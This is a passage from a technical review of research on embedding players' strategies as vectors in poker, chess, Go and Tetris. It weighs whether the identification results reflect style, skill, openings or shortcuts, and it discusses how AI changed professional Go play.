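The choice of players is a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about expertise. Networks with random weights have learned nothing, and some play terribly, which makes their payoffs easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues also tested Kuhn poker programs that had trained against one another. The contrastive vectors removed only 20.4 per cent of the error in predicting these programs' payoffs against a random opponent, compared with 71.1 per cent for random networks. Experts' payoffs should be even harder to predict, because experts have all stopped making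 the obvious mistakes.

### Aggressive and passive players

The researchers also plotted 1,000 random Kuhn programs with t-SNE and coloured each by how often it bet. Aggressive programs gathered at the top and passive ones at the bottom when the plot used contrastive vectors, but the colours were mixed when it used compressed weights. The plot is good evidence that the contrastive vectors contain information about betting frequency. In a separate test that supports this conclusion, a classifier used the contrastive vectors to sort programs into five levels of aggression with 79.7 per cent accuracy in Kuhn and 56.0 per cent in Leduc, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

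However, the honest player and the bluffer would have the same colour, because colour shows only how often a player bets. An encoder could produce the whole picture by counting bets and ignoring the cards, although the identification results suggest that this one learned more. To test whether the vectors encode strategy, the researchers could compare programs that bet equally often and see whether the vectors predict which cards they bet with.

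An encoder can recognise a player by which actions are common, or by which situations come up, without learning how the player responds to each situation. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, call these clues shortcuts. They test for shortcuts by changing the situations while keeping the players the same. In Formula 1, they held out the Monaco track and tried to identify drivers there. The best method identified the right driver 19 per cent of the time.

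Kang and Narasimhan's method fits a vector to each record so that a shared network, given the vector and a situation, reproduces the player's action. On the longest Hopper records, it identified every policy correctly, compared with 50 to 76 per cent for three alternatives. On online chess games, its accuracy was 50 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the best alternative. They suggest that the other methods can do well in chess by using repeated openings and other regularities, without learning the full policy.

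### When nobody knows who played

All these methods need to know which actions belong to the same record. Stock exchanges often publish orders without saying who placed them. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, tried to group such orders by strategy:

1. They trained a single model to predict an order from the state of the market, using everyone's orders together.
2. For each order, they calculated how much each feature of the market, such as a recent price trend, had contributed to the model's prediction. These contributions are called SHAP values.
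3. They sorted the lists of contributions with k-means.

A feature's SHAP value is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the prediction is 0 with no features, 0.6 with the price trend, 0.2 with trading volume and 1.0 with both. The trend adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.7. The SHAP value of volume is the remaining 0.3.

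In a simulated market, where the true strategies were known, K-SHAP beat the alternatives, but its adjusted Rand index fell from 0.50 with three strategies to 0.35 with four, 0.22 with five and 0.15 with six. K-means on the raw data scored about 0 throughout. Real NASDAQ orders had no true labels, and the researchers assumed three strategies. On these orders, K-SHAP did reasonably well at separating clusters and improving predictions, but it wasn't the best at either. These results can't show that it found real traders' strategies.

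K-SHAP's contributions depend on the market state and the model, not on the order that the trader placed, so two traders who do opposite things in the same state receive identical lists of contributions. K-SHAP may therefore separate strategies partly by when they act, which is one of the shortcuts that Kang and Narasimhan warn about. Coletta and colleagues acknowledge that identical states are a problem and suggest using several models.

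### Situations that never came up

Even a complete record of a player's games may not determine their policy. Suppose two Kuhn poker players differ only in what they do when they hold a queen, check and then face a bet, where one calls and the other folds. Against an opponent who never bets, they play identically, so a vector computed from those games cannot distinguish them, however many games are recorded. Games against an opponent who does bet would quickly reveal the difference.

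This is the coverage problem, and it especially affects experts' records. Strong players avoid many bad positions, so their games contain little evidence of how they would play from those positions. Fraschini and colleagues point out that even two policies with nearly identical action probabilities can end up in very different situations, because each small difference changes what comes next.

Researchers who have the policy itself can choose which situations to test it in. Pacchiano and colleagues offer a second kind of embedding, which records a policy's responses to a chosen set of test states. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) describes a way to learn which test states are most useful for predicting a policy's performance. A later paper, *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), reports that new policies behaved near-optimally after learning from only three such states in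 Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and five in Hopper. A policy's responses to a few well-chosen states can thus reveal a lot about how to do a task well, but states chosen to predict performance may miss differences in style.

Test states can also mislead. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) gives an example in which comparing actions is misleading, partly because the comparison includes states that a player can never reach. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a more direct approach, which is to run two policies, note each state in which they choose different actions, and continue both from there to see what follows from each choice.

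A person might work through only a few dozen test positions, so a human player's vector has to come mainly from the games that person happened to play.

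## Do vectors that identify a chess player capture the player's style?

A network can identify an amateur chess player among 2,844 from 100 of their games, even without the opening moves. Identifying people from their decisions alone is called behavioural stylometry. The results show that players have stable habits, but a vector that captures those habits may not capture style, because a player's openings, strength and historical period also affect their games.

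### From moves to a player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, used games from the website Lichess, mostly by amateurs with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. They trained their network on 63.7 million fast games by 16,181 players. It builds a player's vector in three steps:

1. **Move features.** Each move enters the network as two boards, one before the move and one after. Layers like those in AlphaZero turn the pair into 320 numbers.
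2. **Game vector.** A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, combines the features of one player's moves in a game, taking account of their order. The result is a list of 512 numbers.
3. **Player vector.** The average of a player's game vectors, called the centroid, represents the player.

The loss comes from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording is of a particular person's voice. Each training batch contains 20 games by each of 40 players, with a stretch of 32 moves from each game. Let y be the vector of one game by player j, and cₖ the centroid of player k. Then

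Sₖ = w cos(y, cₖ) + b,

L = −Sⱼ + log Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

The cosine measures how similar two vectors are, and the network learns w and b. Like the contrastive training of the poker programs, this loss pulls each player's games together and pushes different players' games apart. However, it compares each game with players' averages instead of with single records. The program leaves y out when it computes the centroid of y's own player, since any game resembles an average that includes it.

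To identify a player, the network makes one vector from 100 of their games and compares it with a vector made from 100 other games by each candidate. It picks the candidate whose vector is at the smallest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The network needs no further training to handle a new player. The baseline records only five successive moves by the player in each game and averages them across games. The table gives results for players whose games were not used in training.

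| Players to identify | Candidates | Five-move baseline | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, from move 15 | 2,844 | 24% | 86% |
| Amateurs, whole games | 2,844 | 93% | 98% |
| Top players, from move 15 | 2,157 | 4% | 31% |
| Top players, whole games | 2,157 | 65% | 55% |

The network's 86 per cent accuracy is far above chance, since guessing would be right about once in 2,844 attempts. The network did almost as well on players who were not in its training data as on those who were, and it reached most of its accuracy with 50 games. When the researchers widened the pool to 41,184 players, including many who had played much less, the network still identified 54 per cent.

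### Cutting the opening does not remove it

Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them, which is why five moves are enough to identify 93 per cent of amateurs. McIlroy-Young and colleagues started most of their tests at move 15 so that the network would have to rely on decisions the players hadn't memorised. But the pawns at move 15 are usually still where the opening left them, and the network receives the whole board with every move, so it could still use the opening to identify the player.

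Several of the study's results suggest that the network uses these traces. The researchers drew a t-SNE map of the top players, using only moves from 15 onwards, and coloured it by each player's favourite first move. The colours formed clear regions. t-SNE can create false gaps between groups, but it does not use the colours, so the vectors must contain information about openings. The researchers took the map as a sign that the vectors reflect "stylistic preferences", but it is equally consistent with a network that recognises pawn structures.

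The network also gave most weight to the earliest moves it received, wherever the game started.

A more direct test split one player's games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn and those that opened with the queen's pawn. On average, the centroids of the two sets were 0.27 apart in cosine distance, about as far from each other as from other players' centroids. The researchers mention this as advice for people who want to stay anonymous, but it is also one of the paper's most informative results. If the vector described a way of playing that stays the same across openings, the two centroids should have been much closer to each other than to those of other players.

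The two first moves lead to different kinds of position, and a player may, for example, attack in one and manoeuvre in the other. In that case, the vector would describe the player's style only in certain openings, and nobody could use it to predict how they would play in others.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a second network only on stretches that began at move 15 or later. Among 232 players, it identified 39 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent for the main network on the same task. The researchers conclude that the main network probably uses what it learned about openings even when it is tested on later moves. Part of the gap may instead exist because many games end before move 47 and so gave the second network less than a full stretch to learn from. Its 39 per cent is still about 90 times better than guessing, though some of that could come from pawn structures too.

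Splitting each player's games at random also made the task easier, because both sets of 100 cover the same years and openings. Taking the known games from one year and the unknown ones from several years later would show how well the vectors still identify players who have changed their openings.

Openings are arguably part of style. For *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 chess players, arbiters and other experts, many from university teams. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88 per cent chose a leaning towards attack or defence, 68 per cent chose attitude to risk and 60 per cent chose openings. But two players would get similar vectors if one picked quiet openings because they prefer to avoid complications and the other played the same openings because of what a coach taught them at the age of eight.

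### Is it only skill?

Weak players make different mistakes from strong ones, so a network could narrow down the candidates by estimating how well someone plays. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this by limiting the candidates to players in the same 100-point rating band. Accuracy was 92.6 per cent with about 500 candidates rated around 1900, and at least as high in the other bands. Having fewer candidates partly explains why accuracy was higher than the 86 per cent in the main test, but the result shows that skill alone can't explain how the network identifies players.

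Players with the same rating still play different openings, and the researchers didn't control for both at once. Comparing players who have the same rating and play the same opening would be a stricter test of style.

Accuracy fell to 31 per cent among top players, who included the world champion. Given whole games, the network did worse than the five-move baseline, which uses only the openings. Adding the 2,844 amateurs to the candidates hardly changed the result, so the network seldom mistook a top player for an amateur. The vectors therefore contain information that correlates with strength, though this could partly reflect the speed of the games or the website, since the top players' games came from two sites and included all time limits.

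The low accuracy has two possible explanations. Top players may be more alike, because they know the same theory and more often find the best move. Or the network may not have learned how top players differ, because it was trained on amateurs. The researchers trained another network on top players, and it did even worse, at 11 per cent, which they took as support for the first explanation. However, that network was trained on only 1,813 players, compared with 16,181 for the first, and a network trained on 400 amateurs also did badly, so the smaller training set may explain the result.

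Frisoni and colleagues used a different network to identify ten elite grandmasters from pictures of the board. The right player was among the five nearest candidates 80 per cent of the time and among the three nearest 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 and 30 per cent for guessing. They had only 1,000 training games per player, so better methods might be more accurate. But the players whose tacit strategies would be most interesting are the hardest to tell apart.

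### Knowing who is playing changes few predictions

A vector that only identifies players can't show what they would do next. Other work trains networks to predict human moves, beginning with Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from players at one level. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the set with a single network that receives one vector for the player's rating group and another for the opponent's. This network predicted 53.25 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 51.39 per cent for the best of the three Maia networks tested.

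Maia-2 also models improvement more believably. The probability of the correct move should generally rise with the rating. It rose steadily through all the levels in 27 per cent of sampled positions with Maia-2, but in only 1 per cent with the separate Maia networks.

Two players with the same rating get the same predictions from Maia-2, so it shows how much of a person's play follows from their level. A personal vector has to improve on that. Earlier attempts to tune Maia to one person needed about 5,000 games, which fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, present Maia4All, which needs about 20:

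1. They continue to train Maia-2 on very active players from every rating group, called prototypes, and give each one a personal vector.
2. A second network reads a new player's moves and finds the most similar prototypes.
3. The new player's vector starts as a weighted average of the prototypes' vectors.
4. Further training adjusts this vector, and nothing else, to predict the new player's moves better.

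The researchers tested the method on 110 new players, leaving out the first five moves by each side.

| Method, with about 20 games per player | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the player's rating | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector | 51.9% |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating group's vector | 52.5% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar players | 53.2% |

The comparison supports their design, since both the prototypes and the better starting point helped. With 500 games, accuracy rose only to 53.7 per cent. No method could get near 100 per cent, because people don't always make the same move in the same position, but Maia4All could predict most of what it predicts about a person from their rating alone. Similarly, in a t-SNE map of the starting vectors, the players lie roughly along a line from weak to strong, with some spread around it that may reflect style.

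The matching network also identifies players well. From about 20 games, it picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89 per cent accuracy, although these were prototypes it had been trained to recognise.

A player can be easy to identify even though knowing their identity improves predictions by less than two percentage points, because small differences add up over many moves. Suppose two players keep facing a choice between the same two moves, and one picks the first move 52 per cent of the time while the other picks it 48 per cent of the time. Knowing who is playing lets us predict 52 per cent of the choices correctly instead of 50. But if we had 100 games by one of them, with 30 such choices in each, we could identify the player from those 3,000 choices about 98.6 per cent of the time.

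High identification accuracy shows that players differ consistently, but it is very weak evidence of how much they differ. A slight habit of castling one move earlier than other people could help the network identify a player as much as a deep strategic preference could.

### Eight grandmasters meet

Frisoni and colleagues distinguish a player's *persona*, which is what makes them individual, from their *style*, a broad category such as attacking or positional, so two grandmasters can share a style but have different personas. In their survey, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that professionals are recognisable from their moves. When asked to assign a style to each of ten grandmasters, respondents largely agreed on only four, classing Anand, Nakamura and Vachier-Lagrave as attacking and Caruana as positional. Chess players thus seem surer that a player is recognisable than of how to describe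 what makes them so.

The researchers also trained a separate small language model on each grandmaster's games. For nine of the ten, the player's own model predicted their moves better than the other models did on average. Across all ten, the advantage was about 1.7 percentage points. The advantage was largest in the opening, but each model also gave higher probabilities to its own player's moves in the middlegame and endgame. Frisoni and colleagues say this rules out memorised openings as the explanation. It does show that memorised opening moves aren't the whole explanation, but part of the later advantage may still come from familiarity with the middlegames that a player's openings lead to, because each model reads the game from the first move and was trained on more of those positions.

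Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tried the harder task of predicting what happens when two players meet, using models not trained on their games against each other. The eight players included Carlsen, Caruana and Aronian. Hanna trained a network without any of their games, then fitted a vector to each player from their games against opponents outside the group. Hanna kept the 1,609 games between the eight players for testing.

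Hanna fitted the vectors in two ways. One method replaces the network's rating vector with a personal vector of 128 numbers. The other takes the network's five most likely moves and makes each more or less likely, depending on how well the move fits the player. For all eight players, under both methods, the player's own vector predicted their held-out moves better than any of the other seven players' vectors. But the improvement over a general model was tiny. On average, the replacement method raised the probability of the player's actual move by only about 0.7 per cent, for example from 40 per cent to about 40.3 per cent.

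The models then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs. Hanna compared the results with those of the real games using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 50 per cent of the real games between two players were draws and each player won 25 per cent, and the simulated shares were 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the distance would be 0.1.

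| Distance from the real games | Replacing the rating vector | Re-ranking five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Results, general model | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| Results, personal models | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Openings, general model | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Openings, personal models | 0.537 | 0.437 |

The vectors from both methods identified all eight players, but the methods had learned different things. Re-ranking brought the openings much closer to the real ones but did not improve the results. Replacing the rating vector improved the results somewhat and the openings a little. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the identification test alone.

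Hanna tested whether it mattered which vector went with which player by assigning the eight vectors to the eight players in all 40,320 possible ways. For openings under re-ranking, the correct assignment gave the closest match, and wrong assignments were on average worse than the general model. For results, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th under re-ranking but 143rd under the replacement method.

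The size of the opening improvement is less certain. Each pair had only 25 to 131 real games, and samples that small would differ noticeably from even a perfect model. Hanna estimated that this effect was smaller for the personal models than for the general one, and that the difference accounted for about half of the observed improvement. The ranking of assignments is better evidence because it compares personal models with one another.

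Amadeus measured only openings and results, so it can't show whether the models would reproduce the plans that one grandmaster uses against another. The openings showed much more clearly than the results that the vectors belonged to particular people, as they had in the amateur study.

### A better style score with worse predictions

Counting correctly predicted moves may be the wrong way to measure style. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that it lowers a model's score for varying its play as people do. They fitted a Maia-2 vector to each of 16 leading players of the past, from Capablanca to Anand. They also tried adding a search that explores 100 continuations before choosing each move.

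Their alternative measure compares distributions of moves using the **Jensen-Shannon divergence**. Let P be the player's distribution, with probabilities pᵢ, and Q the model's. M is their average, so mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. Then

D(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ),

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

The result is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common.

Suppose that in some position a player chooses three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that picks moves at random with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. It matches the player's actual move with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 per cent. A model that always picks the favourite is right 50 per cent of the time. For that model, M is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), which gives

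D(P‖M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 log₂ 2 + 0.2 log₂ 2 ≈ 0.208,

D(Q‖M) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415,

and a divergence of about 0.31 bits. The less faithful model is thus the more accurate one, and on this point Sogliuzzo and colleagues are right.

But a divergence can also be misleading if it pools many positions. Suppose a player always castles in one position and always pushes a pawn in another, and the two positions come up equally often. A model that pushes the pawn in the first and castles in the second never makes the player's move. Yet both castle half the time and push the pawn half the time, so the pooled divergence is 0.

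Sogliuzzo and colleagues do pool positions. They represent each move by the boards before and after it, compress that representation to 128 numbers with an autoencoder and then to two with UMAP, and divide the resulting map into a grid of 225 squares. The style score is the divergence between the distributions of the player's moves and the model's moves across the squares. Because the boards are included, a swap between positions that lie far apart on the map would change the score. The score can't distinguish moves that fall in the same square, and with so few squares, a great many moves must share one.

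| Average for 16 players | Moves predicted | Style score (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

With search, the model predicted far more moves incorrectly, but its style score improved. The researchers suggest that search may lead to the kind of moves the player tends to make, even when they aren't the exact moves the player made. They also warn that the improvement may come partly from smoothing, in which search and the compression spread the moves more evenly over the map.

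This warning matters in the worked example because, without search, the models always played their most likely move, which makes a distribution too narrow even if the probabilities behind it are perfect. Anything that added variety might have lowered the score. Two simple checks, which the paper does not report, would be to let the model without search pick moves at random according to its own probabilities, and to add search to Maia-2 without a personal vector. If either version scored about 0.10, the improvement would have little to do with imitating a particular player.

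The score distinguishes the players from one another. The divergence was never above 0.069 between two sets of games by the same player, and never below 0.101 between different players. The models with search had an average divergence of 0.101 from the players they imitated, so by this measure a typical model was about as far from its player as the two most similar players were from each other.

Some of the separation between players may also come from the eras in which they played. Capablanca was at his best in the 1920s and Anand in the 2000s, and opening theory changed greatly in between. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they measured may partly reflect such changes, and they found low divergences between several players from similar periods. Comparing only players active in the same decade would reduce this effect.

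### Giving every player the same positions

Openings and historical period affect which positions appear in a player's games. One way to remove this effect is to give every player's model the same positions. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes vectors that make this possible. The paper's network has a shared set of small adjustments to its weights, and each player has a vector of 256 numbers that controls how strongly each adjustment applies. The network can then use a player's vector to predict that player's moves.

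They fitted vectors to 47,864 Lichess players and identified players among them with 94.4 per cent accuracy from 100 games. This figure appears to include openings, because they compare their method with the whole-game results of McIlroy-Young and colleagues. They also split the games of 50 players into 50 parts per player and fitted a vector to each part. Vectors from the same player were much more alike than vectors from different players, but each player's parts would have contained the same mixture of openings.

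The researchers ran models of five players on the same 131,072 positions and used formulas from the chess program Stockfish to measure features of the chosen moves, such as how much danger a move creates for a king. These measurements differed clearly between the five models. Since the positions were identical, the differences must have come from how the models chose moves.

Omi and colleagues then changed the vectors to see whether the play changed. They averaged the vectors of players whose models scored unusually high on one property, such as making use of a pair of bishops, and subtracted the average vector of all players. Adding the result to the vectors of 2,000 random players increased that property in their models' play, with modest effects on other properties. The same method worked for king danger. This is better evidence that the vectors capture style than identifying players is,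 because it shows that moving a vector in a particular direction changes the play in a describable way.

The vectors also contain information about skill. When the researchers moved gradually from a weak player's vector to a strong player's, the model's results against the strong player improved roughly in proportion. Players who use their bishops well may also be stronger than average, so a direction labelled "bishop pair" could include some general skill. Choosing players from a single rating group would help separate style from skill.

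All these measurements describe the models' moves rather than the players'. Someone who has always opened with the king's pawn has left no record of how they handle most queen's-pawn positions, so their model's moves there have to be based on other people's games. That part of the profile might be right, but a researcher could find out only by showing the player those positions and checking whether the personal vector predicts their choices better than their rating does.

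## Which patterns of behaviour are signs of expertise?

Researchers need to connect a pattern of play to performance before they call it a sign of expertise, because a habit can identify a player without helping them win. The expert-performance approach starts from this requirement. It was developed by colleagues of Anders Ericsson and by Ericsson himself, who also helped develop the theory of thinking aloud. Under this approach, expertise is superior performance that a person can reproduce on tasks typical of the field, so a title or thirty years' experience isn't enough. In chess, a suitable task is to choose moves in unfamiliar positions from real games. Once researchers know who chooses better, they can ask what those players do differently.

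Psychologists often compare people at the extremes of skill. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* explains that comparing experts with novices makes differences easier to detect. However, the two groups differ in many ways at once, and some of these differences have nothing to do with winning.

A pattern is a correlate of skill if better players in a sample show it more often or less often than weaker ones. It is a predictor if it also helps estimate the skill of players outside that sample. It is a cause if changing it would change how well someone performs.

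Captures in the board game Go show why the distinction matters. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point beside it. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found many captures in beginners' games and far fewer in strong amateurs' games. The number of captures therefore correlates with skill and would probably help to predict a new player's rank. But a beginner would not improve by refusing to capture anything. Strong players' games contain few captures because both sides know how to keep their groups safe.

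### Strategic tension

Cerioli and colleagues set out to measure how much the different parts of a Go board depend on one another. They adapted a method from *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), in which some of the same researchers drew links between chess pieces that threaten or defend one another.

In the Go version, the program KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. Each group of stones and each contested zone becomes a node in a network. A contested zone is a connected patch of empty points where the absolute value of the estimate is between 0.05 and 0.75.

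To find the links, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and run KataGo again. Let Δᵢ be the change in ownership around node i. After five such trials, the strength of the link between nodes i and j is

w(i, j) = exp(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19.

Here d is the distance between the nodes, and L is √(m/π), where m is the number of legal moves. L falls from about 10 with 300 legal moves to about 6 with 100, so links between distant nodes weaken as the board fills. The E terms strengthen links between groups that are close to capture. They also strengthen links between a contested zone and a group if the zone is large or the group has many empty points beside it.

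Strategic tension is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, of the table of link strengths. It can be pictured as a growth rate. Every node starts with a score of 1, and each round replaces every node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, each multiplied by the strength of the link. In the long run, the scores grow by an average factor of λ₁ per round. Three links of strength 1 give a λ₁ of 1 if they join six nodes in separate pairs, but a λ₁ of 2 if they join three nodes in a triangle. Two separate triangles still give 2, because λ₁ depends only on the most tangled part of the board.

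The researchers then added up the average tension over the first 200 moves to get a "tension load" for each set of games. Among amateurs, the load fell as rank rose. Beginners had a far higher load than random play, players of about 10 kyu (a modest amateur rank) roughly matched it, and the best amateurs came close to modern professionals.

Professionals' tension moved the other way over time. It was fairly level from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The peak followed AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A straight line fitted to the averages for twelve periods from 1980 to 2026, most of them four years long, accounts for 64 per cent of the variation between those averages (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). Single games vary much more than the averages do, and a straight line poorly describes a level stretch followed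 by a rise.

### Beginners, random moves and experts

We can't judge how good players are from their tension load. Random moves produced more tension than professionals or engines did for most of the game, and beginners produced even more. In chess, by contrast, tension rises with skill, according to Cerioli and colleagues.

Tension can be high for several reasons. Beginners place stones next to the previous ones and keep fighting there, so their groups have strong, short links. Random moves scatter weak groups across the board and leave nearly everything unsettled. As the researchers replaced a growing share of KataGo's moves with random ones, tension rose steadily towards the level of random play. Experts may keep several distant areas unresolved on purpose, so that one move affects them all. Three groups tangled together in a corner and three spread across the board have the same λ₁ if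 their links are equally strong.

To separate these cases, the researchers plotted each set of games by two other measures, the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. Beginners had short distances and many captures, and random play had very long distances. Professionals and evenly matched engines fell in a region of their own. The plot shows tension only as the size of each marker, so distance and captures alone separate the experts from the beginners.

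The tension load also depends on the opponent. When KataGo searched 1,000 positions per move against a copy of itself that searched only two, the tension load rose sharply and the stronger side won by an average of 58 points. Games from computer tournaments, which often pair unequal programs, also had very high tension. Mismatches don't fully explain this, since the tournament games still had more tension than professional games that ended with similar margins.

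Cerioli and colleagues also checked whether tension just tracks who is winning. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in the chance of winning accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much tension changed from move to move. If anything, moves that improved a player's chances slightly reduced the tension. They reasonably conclude that tension measures something different from who is ahead. However, the expert-performance approach requires a link to performance, and this result is no evidence that a professional who raised the tension would win more often.

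### Did AI teach professionals to play this way?

Cerioli and colleagues argue that professional Go players learned from AI to keep more of the board unresolved. Professionals do study with these programs, and tension in their games peaked when one would expect if they had learned this from AI. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo. The researchers connect the start of the rise with early search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. Those programs could not yet beat top professionals on equal terms, so professionals are unlikely to have learned mainly from them.

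The internet is another possible cause. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 human games played since 1600. Openings have changed faster since players began to meet online in the 1990s. The pace of change peaked briefly after AlphaGo and then slowed again. Players had also been moving towards computer-like play long before programs like AlphaGo Zero became public in 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison covering 300 years of games, in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a similar program. Matches became much more frequent after 2017, which suggests that people learned from such programs.

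Different kinds of players may also have entered the tension study's sample over the period, because several of its international tournaments did not exist in 1980. Comparing the same professionals early and late in their careers would help rule this out.

Cerioli and colleagues also argue that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension, because better players have lower tension. But that relationship comes from comparing amateurs of different ranks, and it may not hold for professionals over time.

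The second argument is that simple habits of stone placement are unlikely to explain the rise, because modern professionals have not adopted the tournament engines' habits. Compared with professionals before 2016, they play slightly closer to the previous move, play in contact with enemy stones more often, and have more captures in their games. Beginners differ from experts in the same three ways, and close fighting is what raises beginners' tension. The professionals' changes are much smaller, but closer fighting could still explain part of the rise.

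The title of the study suggests that people now handle complexity better. The researchers counted errors, defined as moves that lose more than three points by KataGo's estimate. In positions where either side could still win, modern professionals made errors on 4.4 per cent of moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for the tournament engines. This comparison leaves out earlier professionals, so it doesn't show whether people have improved. A direct test would compare professionals before and after 2016 in positions with equal tension.

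### Better moves and fewer openings

The evidence that professionals' moves improved is much stronger. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with KataGo's choice. Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose quickly.

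Memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement. About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched KataGo's, but scores for the remaining moves rose too. Scores also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game differs from all earlier games, and for replies to opponents who had departed from KataGo's preferred line.

Shin and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped by encouraging players to try new moves. They defined the novel move in each game as the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. After AI arrived, this move came sooner. They then estimated how quality depended on novelty and period, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game:

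| | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Move made after AI arrived | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 |
| Novel move made after AI arrived (extra effect) | +0.515 |

Before AI, a novel move was about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse (−0.608 + 0.515), so novelty was no longer a sign of a noticeably weaker move, though still not of a better one.

Novel moves are also too rare to explain much of the improvement directly. The researchers examined the first 60 moves of each game, at most one of which counts as novel. The extra improvement of 0.515 therefore adds less than 0.01 points to the average, compared with a general improvement of about 0.6. A new move might still help indirectly, by leading to positions that a player has studied. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved play through novelty or another way.

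Go players' openings became more alike even as they tried new moves. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner, using records of nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total each year before strong programs became public in 2017, and up to 37 per cent afterwards. The chance that two sequences picked at random from the same year would be identical rose from about 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent. One sequence that had almost never appeared rose to 18.7 per cent of the total.

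Beheim found a different trend in the first two moves of the game. Diversity there was lowest in 2012 and rose moderately after AI arrived. Both results can be true, since players may begin in slightly more varied ways and then follow the same few sequences in the corners.

Choi and colleagues had no comparison group, but the shares had been stable for about 15 years and then changed abruptly, so AI is a likely cause. The change was larger among the best players. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those begun by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth.

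Playing these sequences therefore correlated with skill in 2021, although hardly anyone had played some of them in 2015. A network trained to recognise strong players from recent games could rely on the sequences, and would then underrate the champions of 2010. An amateur who memorised them would also look like a professional for eight moves.

The players who adopted the most from AI may not be the ones who improved the most. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves for *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that professionals of all levels improved, but less skilled players gained more. Weaker players had more room to improve, so the new openings may still have helped the best players. But researchers can't use the adoption of a pattern to measure how much it helped.

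### Tetris and four in a row

Researchers can also record many features of play and test which are related to skill. Lindstedt and Gray (2019), in *Distinguishing experts from novices by the Mind’s Hand and Mind’s Eye*, did this with Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces together to complete rows. They had 240 people each play for an hour in a laboratory and recorded 39 features of play for every piece, at up to 16 levels of difficulty.

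They then ran a principal component analysis, which groups features that vary together. For example, if players who place pieces quickly also tend to leave few gaps, both features may go into one component. The analysis found three statistically significant components, each combining perception, decision-making and action in a different way. This fits the idea that Tetris skill has several parts, and that a player can be good at one and weaker at another.

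For this analysis, Lindstedt and Gray used only data from level 1, which everyone plays. Pieces fall faster at higher levels, and experts spend more of their hour there, so data from the whole session would have mixed differences between players with differences between levels. They then used the components to model performance at other levels and among players of different skill, and checked the models on data from a local tournament. Researchers establish that a pattern is a predictor by checking it on new players in this way, but such a check can't show whether teaching someone to play level 1 as experts do would make them better at level 10.

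*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) examines planning depth as a possible cause of skill. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts plan further ahead than novices. Planning depth is hard to estimate in chess because the game is so complex, while many laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan far ahead. The researchers therefore used a game of intermediate difficulty, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row.

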